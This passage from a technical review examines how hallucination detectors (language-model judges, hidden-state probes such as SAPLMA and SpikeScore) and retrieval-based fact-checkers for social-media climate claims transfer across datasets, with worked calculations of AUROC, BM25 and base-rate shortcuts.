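A single threshold works well for MiniCheck but badly for SummaC-Conv. Tuning the threshold for REVEAL, whose claims are steps in a model's reasoning, raised SummaC-Conv from 68% to 87%. SummaC-Conv could separate supported from unsupported REVEAL claims before tuning, so some apparent transfer failures in older detectors are due only to a poor threshold.

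A language model that answers only "yes" or "no" has no threshold to adjust, but it can still be too strict or too lenient. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI, with five "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of verdicts and return a probability for each one instead of writing text. On 2,675 RAGTruth responses, GPT-6 Sol and a decision model called Perplexity Decider had the same balanced accuracy, 82.7%. The decision model cost $0.09 to run, compared with $10.97 for GPT-6 Sol.

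Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%, though some of the responses it flagged could contain errors that RAGTruth's annotators overlooked.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new texts are hallucinated and both judges keep these error rates. Perplexity Decider would catch 34 of the 50 and raise 30 false alarms. GPT-6 Sol would catch 47 and raise 274 false alarms. A newspaper that checks every alarm by hand might prefer Perplexity Decider, while a hospital might prefer GPT-6 Sol because it misses fewer hallucinated texts.

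The balance between missed errors and false alarms can also change from one task to another. Another decision model, jev, missed 49% of the contradictions that researchers had inserted into news, Wikipedia and story documents. When it checked whether responses followed their instructions, it wrongly flagged 56% of the good ones. Making jev flag errors more readily would catch more contradictions but also cause more false alarms, so no single threshold would suit both tasks.

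## Detectors that read a model's internal signals

Entailment checkers and language-model judges use only the text, while internal-signal detectors use the numbers that a language model computes as it processes the text. Each layer of the model represents every token as a list of numbers called its hidden state, which has about 4,000 entries in a typical small model. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and estimates the chance that the text is wrong.

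Probes take very little compute to run when the model has already computed its hidden states. They can do well on data like their training data, but on other data they often do little better than chance. Either models have no internal sign of error that is common to different kinds of data, or current probes miss it.

### How SAPLMA works

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, a probe that many later studies use as a baseline. Its dataset contains 6,084 short statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, roughly half of them true. For most topics, a program filled in sentences from a table of facts. It made a false version of "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" by replacing 1 with 34, a value from another row.

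The researchers fed each statement to a language model and saved the hidden state of the last token at one layer. SAPLMA is a neural network with three hidden layers that reads this state. Let $h_i$ be the hidden state for example $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the example is hallucinated and 0 if it is correct, and let $p_W(h_i)$ be the probe's estimated probability of a hallucination, where $W$ stands for the probe's weights. Training looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss, given here as in Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Beyond In-Domain Detection*:

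$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i \log p_W(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p_W(h_i)\big)\Big]$$

If the probe gives a hallucinated example a 0.9 probability of being hallucinated, that example adds $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ to the sum. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. Training changes the probe's weights but not the language model's.

Azaria and Mitchell tested each topic with a probe trained on the other five topics. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where chance is 50%. Asking OPT-6.7B directly whether each statement was true gave 54%, even with a few worked examples in the prompt.

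This is transfer between topics, and the kind of sentence barely changes. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, on 245 sentences that OPT wrote. Part of the loss came from the threshold, because SAPLMA classified about 70% of these sentences as true when only 49% were. Tuning the threshold on some of the new sentences raised accuracy to between 65% and 71%.

A probe's loss function rewards any pattern that predicts the label, even one unrelated to truth. Hidden states also encode a text's topic, length, grammar and format, and a probe can use any of these if they differ between the true and false examples in its training data. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (Levinstein and Herrmann) found that SAPLMA's accuracy dropped to chance on negated versions of the test sentences. The probe may have learned something like "true and contains no negation".

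Azaria and Mitchell's examples can't rule this out. Of the 17 statements they list with SAPLMA's scores, only two contain a negation: "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, so a probe that labelled every negated statement false would get them right.

### A rule that looks only at the task

A probe can also score well by recognising which part of a dataset a text came from. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues showed how well a probe can score this way on RAGTruth, which combines news summaries, answers to everyday questions and descriptions of businesses.

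The study focused mainly on ReDeEP, then a leading internal-signal method. ReDeEP assumes that a model hallucinates when it relies on its memory instead of the supplied documents. It measures how strongly the model attends to the documents and how much the model's feed-forward layers, which are thought to store memorised knowledge, change its predictions. Weak attention and large changes produce a high score.

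For comparison, the researchers wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. The table gives results for responses by Llama-2 7B. The semantic entropy probe uses one hidden state to estimate how much repeated answers would vary in meaning.

| Detector | AUROC | Correlation with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Task-type rule | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| SAPLMA | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.71 | 0.34 |
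| ReDeEP, scored by token | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| ReDeEP, scored by passage | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The rule performs as well as two trained probes and almost as well as ReDeEP, without using the response at all. It works because Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

Base rates alone can produce such a score. For example, 100 descriptions with an error rate of 86% and 100 summaries with an error rate of 46% include 132 hallucinated texts and 68 correct ones, which form 8,976 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct text.

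| Pair | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated description, correct summary | 86 × 54 = 4,644 | Right order |
| Hallucinated summary, correct description | 46 × 14 = 644 | Wrong order |
| Both texts from the same task | 1,204 + 2,484 = 3,688 | Tie, counts as half |

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{4{,}644 + 3{,}688/2}{8{,}976} \approx 0.72$$

Within either group, every text gets the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. All of the detector's apparent skill comes from telling the groups apart. The three groups in the actual test set had error rates of about 82%, 35% and 34%. For groups of equal size, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.71, the value that Dubanowska and colleagues measured.

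A probe could easily learn this shortcut. The prompts for business descriptions contain JSON data, and a simple classifier that read one hidden state recognised these prompts perfectly. Within each task, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.40 on descriptions, 0.64 on answers and 0.58 on summaries. A logistic regression on the hidden states did better on all three, with 0.66, 0.69 and 0.64. There was some real signal within each task, but much less than the pooled scores suggested.

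### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The five methods had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. Training only on RAGTruth's question-answering examples, the part most like SQuAD, did not help.

ReDeEP has no classifier to train, but its settings still depend on the data. On Dolly, another set of responses based on supplied documents, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth. A "training-free" or "unsupervised" method therefore won't necessarily transfer.

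RAGTruth and SQuAD differ in how they were labelled as well as in their documents. People marked the unsupported words in RAGTruth, while a language model labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. The labelling difference may explain some of the loss, but the scores are so close to chance that they show little sign of a signal shared by both datasets.

### Hallucination neurons

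Vaddi and Vaddi looked for signs of hallucination in individual neurons. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the length of its output weight vector, then trained a logistic regression on these products with a penalty that sets most of the regression's weights to zero. The neurons with non-zero regression weights are the "hallucination neurons".

In Vaddi and Vaddi's transfer matrix, the average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a subject to 0.563 across subjects. It fell in all five models, by amounts ranging from 0.16 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.29 for Phi-3.5-mini. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature and that each domain needs its own detector.

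The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because the task changes along with the subject. For example, mislabeling the sentiment of a financial sentence has little in common with inventing a fact in a summary.

Transfer was best between law and science, where the AUROC reached 0.87 in one model. The researchers suggest this is because both subjects use structured reasoning. But both datasets are multiple-choice, so the shared format could explain the result equally well.

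Some transferred probes did much worse than chance. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, which Vaddi and Vaddi interpret as neurons playing opposite roles in the two subjects. The result may instead come from the code task, which asks whether a program has a security flaw. If a model calls nearly every program vulnerable, nearly all its errors are on safe programs, so the probe can succeed by recognising safe programs. That skill is irrelevant to moral questions and could easily make the probe's predictions there worse than chance. Some test sets were also tiny, with as few as 26 examples.

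The choice of neurons was not very stable either. When the researchers retrained a classifier on the same data with a different random seed, an average of 47% of the neurons chosen in either run were chosen in both. At that rate, two sets of 100 neurons would share about 64. Some of the difference in neurons between subjects would therefore appear even if the subject stayed the same.

Switching off the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, so they seem to correlate with errors in particular datasets rather than cause them.

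### Asking the model first

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary hidden states mix information about whether a statement is true with a lot of irrelevant detail, because they mainly serve to predict the next word. Their method, PRISM, follows the statement with a question such as "Is the above statement correct?" and then reads the hidden state.

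To test whether including the question makes topics more alike, they computed a "truthfulness direction" for each topic, which is the average hidden state of its true statements minus the average for its false ones. The cosine between two topics' directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On SAPLMA's six topics, the cosines ranged from 0.25 to 0.70 without the question and from 0.73 to 0.85 with it. A boundary learned on cities should therefore work better on animals when the question is included.

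The researchers chose the final wording of the question using labelled statements from all six topics, so none of the topics was completely new to the method. Their "domains" are topics and sentence structures, such as negated statements or statements joined by "and", rather than kinds of document.

### SpikeScore

After the model answers, Deng and colleagues' method, SpikeScore, generates follow-up prompts and replies until the dialogue has 20 turns. SAPLMA scores the model's reply at each turn. The idea is that a model that began with a false answer is more likely to contradict itself later, which makes the scores jump.

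If $S_k$ is the probe's score at turn $k$, SpikeScore is the largest absolute second difference:

$$\text{SpikeScore} = \max_k \left| S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1} \right|$$

These invented scores cover five turns for two answers:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | SpikeScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Answer B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

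The second difference at turn 3 is 0.40 − 2 × 0.85 + 0.35 = −0.95 for answer A and 0.63 − 2 × 0.65 + 0.62 = −0.05 for answer B. A probe applied only to the first turn would rate B as more likely to be hallucinated, but SpikeScore flags A because A's score rises sharply and then falls back.

SpikeScore's formula may also help it transfer. If a new dataset adds 0.3 to every score, the second differences stay the same because the added amounts cancel. A steady upward drift also leaves them unchanged, but shrinking or stretching the scores changes them.

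Deng and colleagues trained each probe on one of six datasets and tested it on the other five. The datasets cover trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, conversational questions and two kinds of mathematics. An answer counts as hallucinated if it disagrees with the reference answer. The table gives average AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | What it uses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden state | 0.528 |
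| SAPLMA | Hidden state | 0.576 |
| InterrogateLLM | Attempts to reconstruct the question from the answer, with no training | 0.702 |
| PRISM | Hidden state after a question about correctness | 0.703 |
| ICR Probe | How the hidden states change from layer to layer | 0.744 |
| SpikeScore | Jumps in SAPLMA's score over 20 turns | 0.786 |

The ordinary probes did worse than InterrogateLLM, the best training-free method in the comparison, and PRISM matched it. ICR Probe and SpikeScore clearly beat it, though on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B the two were effectively tied, at 0.746 and 0.747.

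SpikeScore needs 19 further replies for every answer it checks, which removes the main practical advantage of a probe. Much of its benefit seems to come from the conversation. When the researchers replaced SAPLMA with perplexity, a simple measure of how low a probability the model assigns to its own words, SpikeScore still reached 0.716, compared with 0.64 for perplexity alone.

The paper includes a proof that SpikeScore separates hallucinated from correct answers with a probability of at least 0.775. The proof starts from three measurements. Hallucinated answers had an average SpikeScore at least twice the average $\mu$ for correct answers, a standard deviation at most 2.5 times as large, and the standard deviation for correct answers was at most $0.2\mu$. The difference between a random hallucinated answer and a random correct one then has a mean of at least $\mu$ and a variance of at most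 $(0.2\mu)^2(1+2.5^2)=0.29\mu^2$. A standard inequality gives

$$P(\text{difference} > 0) \;\ge\; \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+0.29\mu^2} \approx 0.775$$

This probability is the AUROC. But the bound applies only where the three measurements hold, and the researchers took them from a mixture of datasets. In the main results for the same model, the average AUROC across separate datasets was below 0.775 for three of the six training sets. The proof doesn't show how well SpikeScore would work on legal bills or social-media posts.

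### When the generating model changes

A standard probe also depends on the model whose hidden states it reads, because the 500th number in one model's hidden state has no particular connection to the 500th number in another's. *CHORD* (October 2026) addresses this problem. In its preliminary experiments, detectors trained on one model's raw hidden states and tested on another's had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance level.

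Comparing tokens with one another helped. For tokens at positions $t$ and $t'$ with hidden states $h_t$ and $h_{t'}$, the method computes

$$R(t,t') = e^{-|t-t'|/\tau}\,\lVert h_t - h_{t'} \rVert$$

so nearby tokens with very different states get a high value, and $\tau$ controls how quickly distance in the text reduces it. If a second model stored the same information along rotated axes, these values would not change. Features weighted in this way raised the AUROC to between 0.62 and 0.67. That is still about the same as perplexity (0.63) and well below semantic entropy (0.75), neither of which needs training.

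The full system learns the relations instead of using a fixed formula, and it compares layers and parts of the hidden state as well as tokens. During training, it repeatedly treats one of its source models as new. On model families absent from its training data, it outperformed the other detectors in the comparison. Those tests change the model that generates the text, so they provide little evidence about transfer between genres.

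*Grounding Probes* (October 2026) runs the source, the question and the finished response through a separate "observer" model and applies a probe to the observer's hidden states. The response can therefore come from any model, including a commercial one whose internals are secret. Removing one of RAGTruth's six generating models from the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02.

### The nearest tests of genre

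Nearly all of these experiments test transfer from one question set to another. Deng and colleagues used six question sets, and nine of the 17 datasets in Li and colleagues' benchmark are some form of question answering. Three experiments come closer to testing transfer between genres.

Dubanowska and colleagues trained probes on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another, which changes the source from news articles to business records or web passages. The same annotation rules cover all three tasks. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression on Llama-2 7B's hidden states:

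| Train ↓ / Test → | Answers from web passages | Business descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from web passages | **0.57** | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Business descriptions | 0.56 | **0.56** | 0.45 |
| News summaries | 0.53 | 0.51 | **0.60** |

The average score is 0.58 within a task and 0.52 across tasks. Each test set has 150 responses, so the margin of error on a single score is about 0.1, and most of these scores are compatible with chance. SAPLMA did better on business descriptions after training on news summaries (0.65) than after training on business descriptions (0.53). Because these probes were weak everywhere, the experiment can't establish how much a good probe's score would drop across tasks. The task also changes along with the genre, so either could cause a drop.

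*Grounding Probes* reports far better results within each RAGTruth task, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88 on business descriptions, 0.86 to 0.87 on answers and 0.77 to 0.84 on news summaries, depending on the observer. Because each score covers a single task, it can't come from recognising the task. On HaluEval, without further training, the same probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries.

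RAGTruth contains no dialogue, so a drop in performance on dialogue is unsurprising. AUROC also fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on summaries, even though both datasets summarise news. One likely cause is that the errors in RAGTruth are real mistakes, whereas those in HaluEval were deliberately generated with ChatGPT.

The high score on question answering may be partly due to length. In RAGTruth's question-answering task, length alone detects hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.71, so a probe could learn to flag long answers as hallucinated. This would also help on HaluEval if its false answers tend to be longer. Length explains little of the result on RAGTruth as a whole, where comparing only responses of similar length lowered the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881.

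In the third experiment, Deng and colleagues trained detectors on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, and tested them on RAGTruth with newly retrieved documents. With Llama-3.1-8B, SpikeScore reached 0.82, ICR Probe 0.74 and SAPLMA 0.60. The researchers report each detector's score only for the whole dataset, so it isn't clear how well SpikeScore did on any particular kind of document.

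No study appears to have trained a probe on news summaries and tested it on summaries of scientific papers, bills or social-media threads.

### No common signal, or poor probes

A failed transfer test doesn't show which explanation is right, because a probe that learned a shortcut will fail even if the model has a general sign of error. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations more clearly in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements by adding typos, using unusual word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested a new probe on each version, so no probe had to transfer.

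Probes on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states achieved an AUROC of at least 0.96 on SAPLMA's statements with the original wording, but the score fell steadily as the text became less like ordinary writing, as measured by perplexity. The decline appeared in all four model families and on all four datasets, even for exam questions that the model answered correctly. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

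This is the best evidence that the signal itself is fragile. It also suggests that the signal could be unreliable on social media, where typos and odd phrasing are normal, although Haller and colleagues did not test real posts. But their trained probes read only the last token, so they may have missed information in other tokens. *Grounding Probes* found that averaging over all the tokens of a response beat reading a single token by at least 0.07 AUROC.

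Other results suggest that poor probes are a large part of the problem. In Deng and colleagues' tests, PRISM used the same classifier as SAPLMA but added one question, which raised the average AUROC from 0.576 to 0.703. The model evidently had some general information about correctness that was not easy to read from the ordinary hidden state.

Overfitting is another avoidable cause. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, and SAPLMA's first layer has about a million weights, but training sets often contain only a few thousand examples. In *Grounding Probes*, an unrestricted probe on the largest observer had a nearly perfect AUROC on its 15,090 training responses but 0.80 on the test set. Compressing each hidden state to 512 numbers raised the test score to 0.89, and a stronger penalty on large weights worked just as well. Similar restrictions might have made many earlier failures less severe.

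At least for question answering, the results therefore suggest that models have a partial common signal that varies with the wording and the task, rather than no common signal at all. Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors and reached a compatible conclusion, that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable score but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Some errors may be impossible to detect from a model's internal signals, however good the probe is. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on facts about 20,000 invented people and controlled how strongly a surname predicted facts such as birth city. Several detectors could spot the models' false answers when the link was weak, but confidence measures and probes both did much worse when it was strong, because the models very confidently gave the usual city for a surname.

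The researchers found the same pattern in larger models answering real factual questions. They grouped the questions by how often the people and things in each question appeared in Wikipedia articles alongside those in the model's answer. In the group with the strongest associations, most detectors were barely better than chance. Such an error is hard for the probe to distinguish from a fact the model knows, but comparing the claim with a reliable document could still expose it.

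## Checking social-media claims against retrieved evidence

A social-media post rarely comes with a source document, so a program has to find evidence before it can check the post. Most systems work in two stages. A retriever searches a collection and returns the few documents that seem most relevant. A verifier then compares the claim with those documents and outputs "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information".

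The verifier does the same job as the detectors described so far, but its verdict also depends on what the search retrieves. In most of the tests below, the claim is a post and the evidence comes from another genre, usually a research abstract. None covers summaries of social-media threads, for which there are almost no labelled examples.

### One post about ice

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system's failure on the paraphrased post "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis". The system retrieved an unrelated paper about sea-surface temperature and answered "not enough information" when the right answer was "supports".

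Many retrievers start with BM25, which scores a document by the words it shares with the claim:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} w_t \cdot \frac{2.5\,f_t}{f_t + 1.5\,(0.25 + 0.75\,L)}$$

Here $f_t$ is how often the word $t$ from the post occurs in the document, and $L$ is the document's length divided by the average document length. The weight $w_t$ is roughly the logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the word, so rarer words have larger weights. Words that don't occur in the document add nothing to its score.

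Suppose that a collection of 394,269 abstracts has "ice" in 30,000 of them and "fast" in 5,000, which gives weights of about 2.6 and 4.4. These two abstracts are invented:

| Abstract | Useful words shared with the post | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites show accelerating mass loss from the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. | ice | 2.6 |
| Ocean swell breaks up fast ice along the Antarctic coast. | fast, ice | 6.9 |

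The first abstract supports the post, but the second scores much higher because polar scientists call sea ice attached to the shore "fast ice". A verifier given the second abstract should output "not enough information", which is correct for that abstract but mislabels the post, since the first abstract supports it.

Dense retrievers turn the claim and each document into vectors and compare those, so a claim containing "disappearing" can match an abstract containing "mass loss". Even with the right abstract, the verifier still has to recognise that the two phrases mean much the same thing.

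Informal style alone doesn't cause the failure. *The ClimateCheck Shared Task* (Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm, 2025) shows results for a post saying that heat waves are on a downward trend, followed by a hashtag. Scientists and the public both use the term "heat waves", and three competing systems all ranked the same paper first and judged that it refutes the post.

Usmanova and colleagues measured the vocabulary gap between a claim and its evidence by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two. The average was 0.047 on ClimateCheck, which pairs posts with scientific abstracts, and 0.087 on SciFact, where experts wrote the claims. The measure falls as documents get longer, but the abstracts in the two datasets are similar in length, so length probably doesn't explain the difference.

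### Posts written by a language model

Most of the 1,325 claims collected for *The ClimateCheck Dataset* (Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm, 2025) were originally formal sentences, mostly from news articles. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote these 887 sentences as tweets. The other 438 claims came from Reddit and Twitter, and the researchers reduced them to single statements. In one of Gemini's rewrites, a sentence about the declining extent and thickness of Arctic sea ice became a tweet that begins "The Arctic sea ice is in trouble!" and ends with two hashtags. The rewrite changed "extent" to "size" and "declined" to "shrinking" but kept "thickness" and "rapidly".

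The way the researchers chose abstracts for labelling probably makes the vocabulary gap look smaller than it is. They used BM25, which ranks texts by shared words, to find 1,000 abstracts per claim, then narrowed these down with other models. An abstract that expressed the same idea in entirely different words would rarely have reached the climate science graduate students who did the labelling.

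The dataset can also be used to test verifiers without retrieval. Abu Ahmad and colleagues gave the claims and their labelled abstracts to three entailment models trained on general sentence pairs. Even with the right abstracts, all three had an accuracy of 43%, while always answering "not enough information" would score 44%. Yi-1.5-9B, a small general-purpose language model, reached 61%.

### Nine models on four datasets

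In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues tested the whole process from retrieval to verdict on four datasets, which they grouped by type of evidence and origin of the claims.

| Evidence | Expert or curated claims | Real-world or social claims |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | SciFact: 1,409 claims, 5,183 abstracts | ClimateCheck: 3,199 claims, 394,269 abstracts |
| Web or Wikipedia | AVeriTeC: 5,783 claims, 32,818 web documents | ClimateFEVER: 7,675 claims, 5,240 Wikipedia pages |

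The columns are a rough guide, because AVeriTeC's claims also circulated in public before fact-checking websites investigated them. Only ClimateCheck consists entirely of claims in the style of social media.

The nine models include a random guesser, two simple classifiers based on word counts, and two small transformers, DistilRoBERTa and Longformer. The researchers trained the four classifiers on each dataset separately and gave them only the claims. The other four models are Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, each used with and without evidence, and without further training.

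The last two systems, AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, came first and second in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. Its rules allowed only open-weight models, 23 GB of graphics memory and one minute per claim, so neither system shows the best performance that was possible.

Recall is the share of the annotated evidence that a retriever finds. The table gives recall as a percentage for the first 5 and the first 20 documents. TF-IDF is another word-matching method.

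| Retriever | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 13 / 13 | 22 / 81 | 8 / 21 | 14 / 34 |
| BM25 | 12 / 12 | 21 / 75 | 6 / 18 | 10 / 28 |
| SANCTUARY | 8 / 17 | 65 / 68 | 12 / 26 | 19 / 30 |
| AIC CTU | 7 / 8 | 73 / 75 | 10 / 12 | 24 / 35 |

The rankings of retrievers can reverse between datasets, but the reversal depends heavily on the measure. With five documents, AIC CTU is the best retriever on SciFact and the worst on AVeriTeC, the dataset it was built for. With 20, TF-IDF leads on SciFact and SANCTUARY leads on AVeriTeC. Under the competition's own score, which compares the retrieved text with annotated questions and answers, AIC CTU beats SANCTUARY on AVeriTeC by 0.54 to 0.22.

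Recall on ClimateCheck was low for every method, partly because its collection is 76 times the size of SciFact's. AIC CTU computes a vector for every document, and Usmanova and colleagues think this design does not scale to nearly 400,000 abstracts, a problem that would have little to do with informal language.

The next table gives macro-F1 for the final verdicts, in per cent. The last column is recalculated from the paper's F1 scores for each label.

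| Model | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateFEVER | ClimateCheck, reported | ClimateCheck, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 23.3 | 33.2 | 21.8 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| TF-IDF classifier | No | 37.1 | 39.6 | 36.8 | 59.5 | 61.6 |
| BM25 classifier | No | 32.2 | 42.3 | 38.6 | 56.9 | 57.2 |
| DistilRoBERTa | No | 37.4 | 42.5 | 32.3 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| Longformer | No | 37.8 | 43.8 | 29.3 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
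| Llama 8B | No | 28.6 | 38.7 | 30.1 | 46.5 | 47.4 |
| Llama 70B | No | 43.4 | 39.3 | 17.5 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Llama 8B | Yes | 39.5 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 28.1 | 32.9 |
| Llama 70B | Yes | 43.2 | 44.9 | 34.7 | 32.0 | 49.9 |
| AIC CTU | Yes | 37.1 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 28.7 | 41.1 |
| SANCTUARY | Yes | 48.2 | 70.0 | 38.9 | 31.5 | 51.0 |

In the paper's main result, SANCTUARY, the best system on SciFact, fell from 0.70 there to 0.31 on ClimateCheck. But its F1 scores for the three ClimateCheck labels are 0.71, 0.45 and 0.37, which average 0.51. All four systems that used evidence have a similar mismatch between their overall score and label average on ClimateCheck, while their figures for the other datasets agree closely. The paper does not explain the mismatch. A fall from 0.70 to 0.51 would still be large, but it would leave SANCTUARY well above chance.

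SANCTUARY's accuracy was 71% on AVeriTeC's web documents and 70% on SciFact's biomedical abstracts, so a new kind of evidence doesn't always lower accuracy. The field, the size of the collection and the style of the claims all change between SciFact and ClimateCheck, so the study can't show that social-media language caused the drop. Usmanova and colleagues looked for climate claims in AVeriTeC to separate the effect of topic, but found only six.

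Replacing the retrieved documents with the annotated (gold) evidence raised the accuracy of the two Llama models by 14 to 22 points, and the researchers conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. On ClimateCheck, though, the gain was only 14 to 15 points. Adding that to the reported accuracy with BM25 evidence would bring Llama 70B to about 50%, below the 54% it scored with no evidence. This estimate is rough because the gains were measured against a different retriever, but it suggests that better retrieval would not have been enough to make evidence improve the model's accuracy on ClimateCheck.

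### Models that never saw the evidence

The four classifiers given only the claims took the top four places on ClimateCheck by either set of figures. Training on about 2,600 ClimateCheck examples gave them an advantage over the systems that used evidence. Even so, a model given only the claim should not be able to determine whether a particular abstract supports it.

Usmanova and colleagues suggest that the wording of the claims reveals their labels. The language model that rewrote the claims could have introduced such clues. For instance, two of the published examples begin with "Apparently", and both are false. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but a classifier would quickly learn one like this if it occurred throughout the dataset. Chundru and Biswas's detector evidently used a similar shortcut when it recognised ChatGPT's false answers without their sources.

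Another possible cause is that the same claims appear in both the training and test data. ClimateCheck has only 958 different claims, so the study's 3,199 "claims" must include many repeats. That total equals the dataset's 3,023 training claim-abstract pairs plus its 176 test claims. Each training claim is paired with nearly four abstracts on average, so a random split would put many claims in both sets. A classifier could then learn that a claim was usually labeled "refuted" and repeat that label. The paper reports removing exact duplicates, which is hard to reconcile with these totals.

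Neither explanation applies to the Llama models, which were not trained on the dataset. Without evidence, they probably relied on climate information from their earlier training. Adding retrieved documents lowered their reported accuracy by 24 points for the 8B model and 19 for the 70B model. If the scores for each label are right, however, the evidence raised the 70B model's macro-F1 from 45% to 50%, and only the 8B model did worse.

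The researchers repeated this comparison with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on small samples. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 38 |
| Retrieved with TF-IDF | 24 | 33 |
| Retrieved, with a second search if needed | 30 | 31 |
| Gold | 55 | 39 |

Poor evidence reduced the model's correct answers on AVeriTeC by 27, far too many to be chance. The documents may not have confused the model, because the study's prompts instruct it to answer "not enough information" when the evidence is insufficient, and following that instruction loses points whenever retrieval fails. The high score without evidence may also come from memory, since the claims and verdicts are on public fact-checking websites.

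On ClimateCheck, providing the gold evidence produced only one more correct answer than providing no evidence. With 55 claims, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the evidence could still have a moderate benefit. But the result gives little reason to think that a high ClimateCheck score requires reading the abstracts.

ClimateCheck is therefore a weak transfer test when a study reports only the final score. A model trained on the dataset can score well without comparing posts with papers, and poor retrieval can lower a transferred system's score. The dataset is more informative when researchers supply the gold abstract, avoid putting the same claim in both the training and test sets, and report how much the system outscores a model given only the claim.

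The labels are a further limitation. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models review 40 errors from the four datasets, and both models classified 38% as labelling mistakes or debatable cases. One was a sarcastic post that the annotators took literally, which said scientists had proved global warming to be fake news. The researchers treat differences of less than 5 points as noise.

### Competitions on scientific claims

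Systems built for ClimateCheck do much better than those Usmanova and colleagues transferred to it. The dataset's creators ran competitions in 2025 and 2026 using the same 176 test claims, none of which appear in the official training data.

The 2025 winner, Ant Bridge, used BM25 to find 5,000 abstracts for each claim. It then reordered the abstracts with several rerankers, models that process a claim and an abstract together. The team had trained these to rank relevant abstracts above similar but unhelpful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the verdicts. The system's top ten abstracts contained 66% of the annotated evidence, and its verdicts had an F1 of 0.73, weighted by how common each label was.

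Ant Bridge also instructed Gemini to answer "not enough information" at least 30% of the time. This builds knowledge of the base rate into the prompt and could hurt performance on a dataset where most of the retrieved evidence is conclusive.

*ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next winner, ClimateSense, used the same retrieval approach, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as its verifier. The table compares the two winners with the 2026 baseline, whose verifier is a small entailment model trained partly on ClimateCheck.

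| System | Recall in first five abstracts | Weighted F1 of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2026 | 0.403 | 0.679 |
| Ant Bridge, 2025 | 0.451 | 0.725 |
| ClimateSense, 2026 | 0.443 | 0.740 |

Retrieval did not improve even though the organisers almost tripled the training data. The baseline's F1 is about twice that of the entailment models not trained on the dataset, so training on it helps a great deal. Without a model given only the claims for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from using the abstracts.

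These verdict scores are not comparable with Usmanova and colleagues' results. The competition judges each verdict against the label for the abstract the system read, and ignores unlabelled abstracts. A system is therefore not penalised for correctly answering "not enough information" when the abstract it retrieved is irrelevant.

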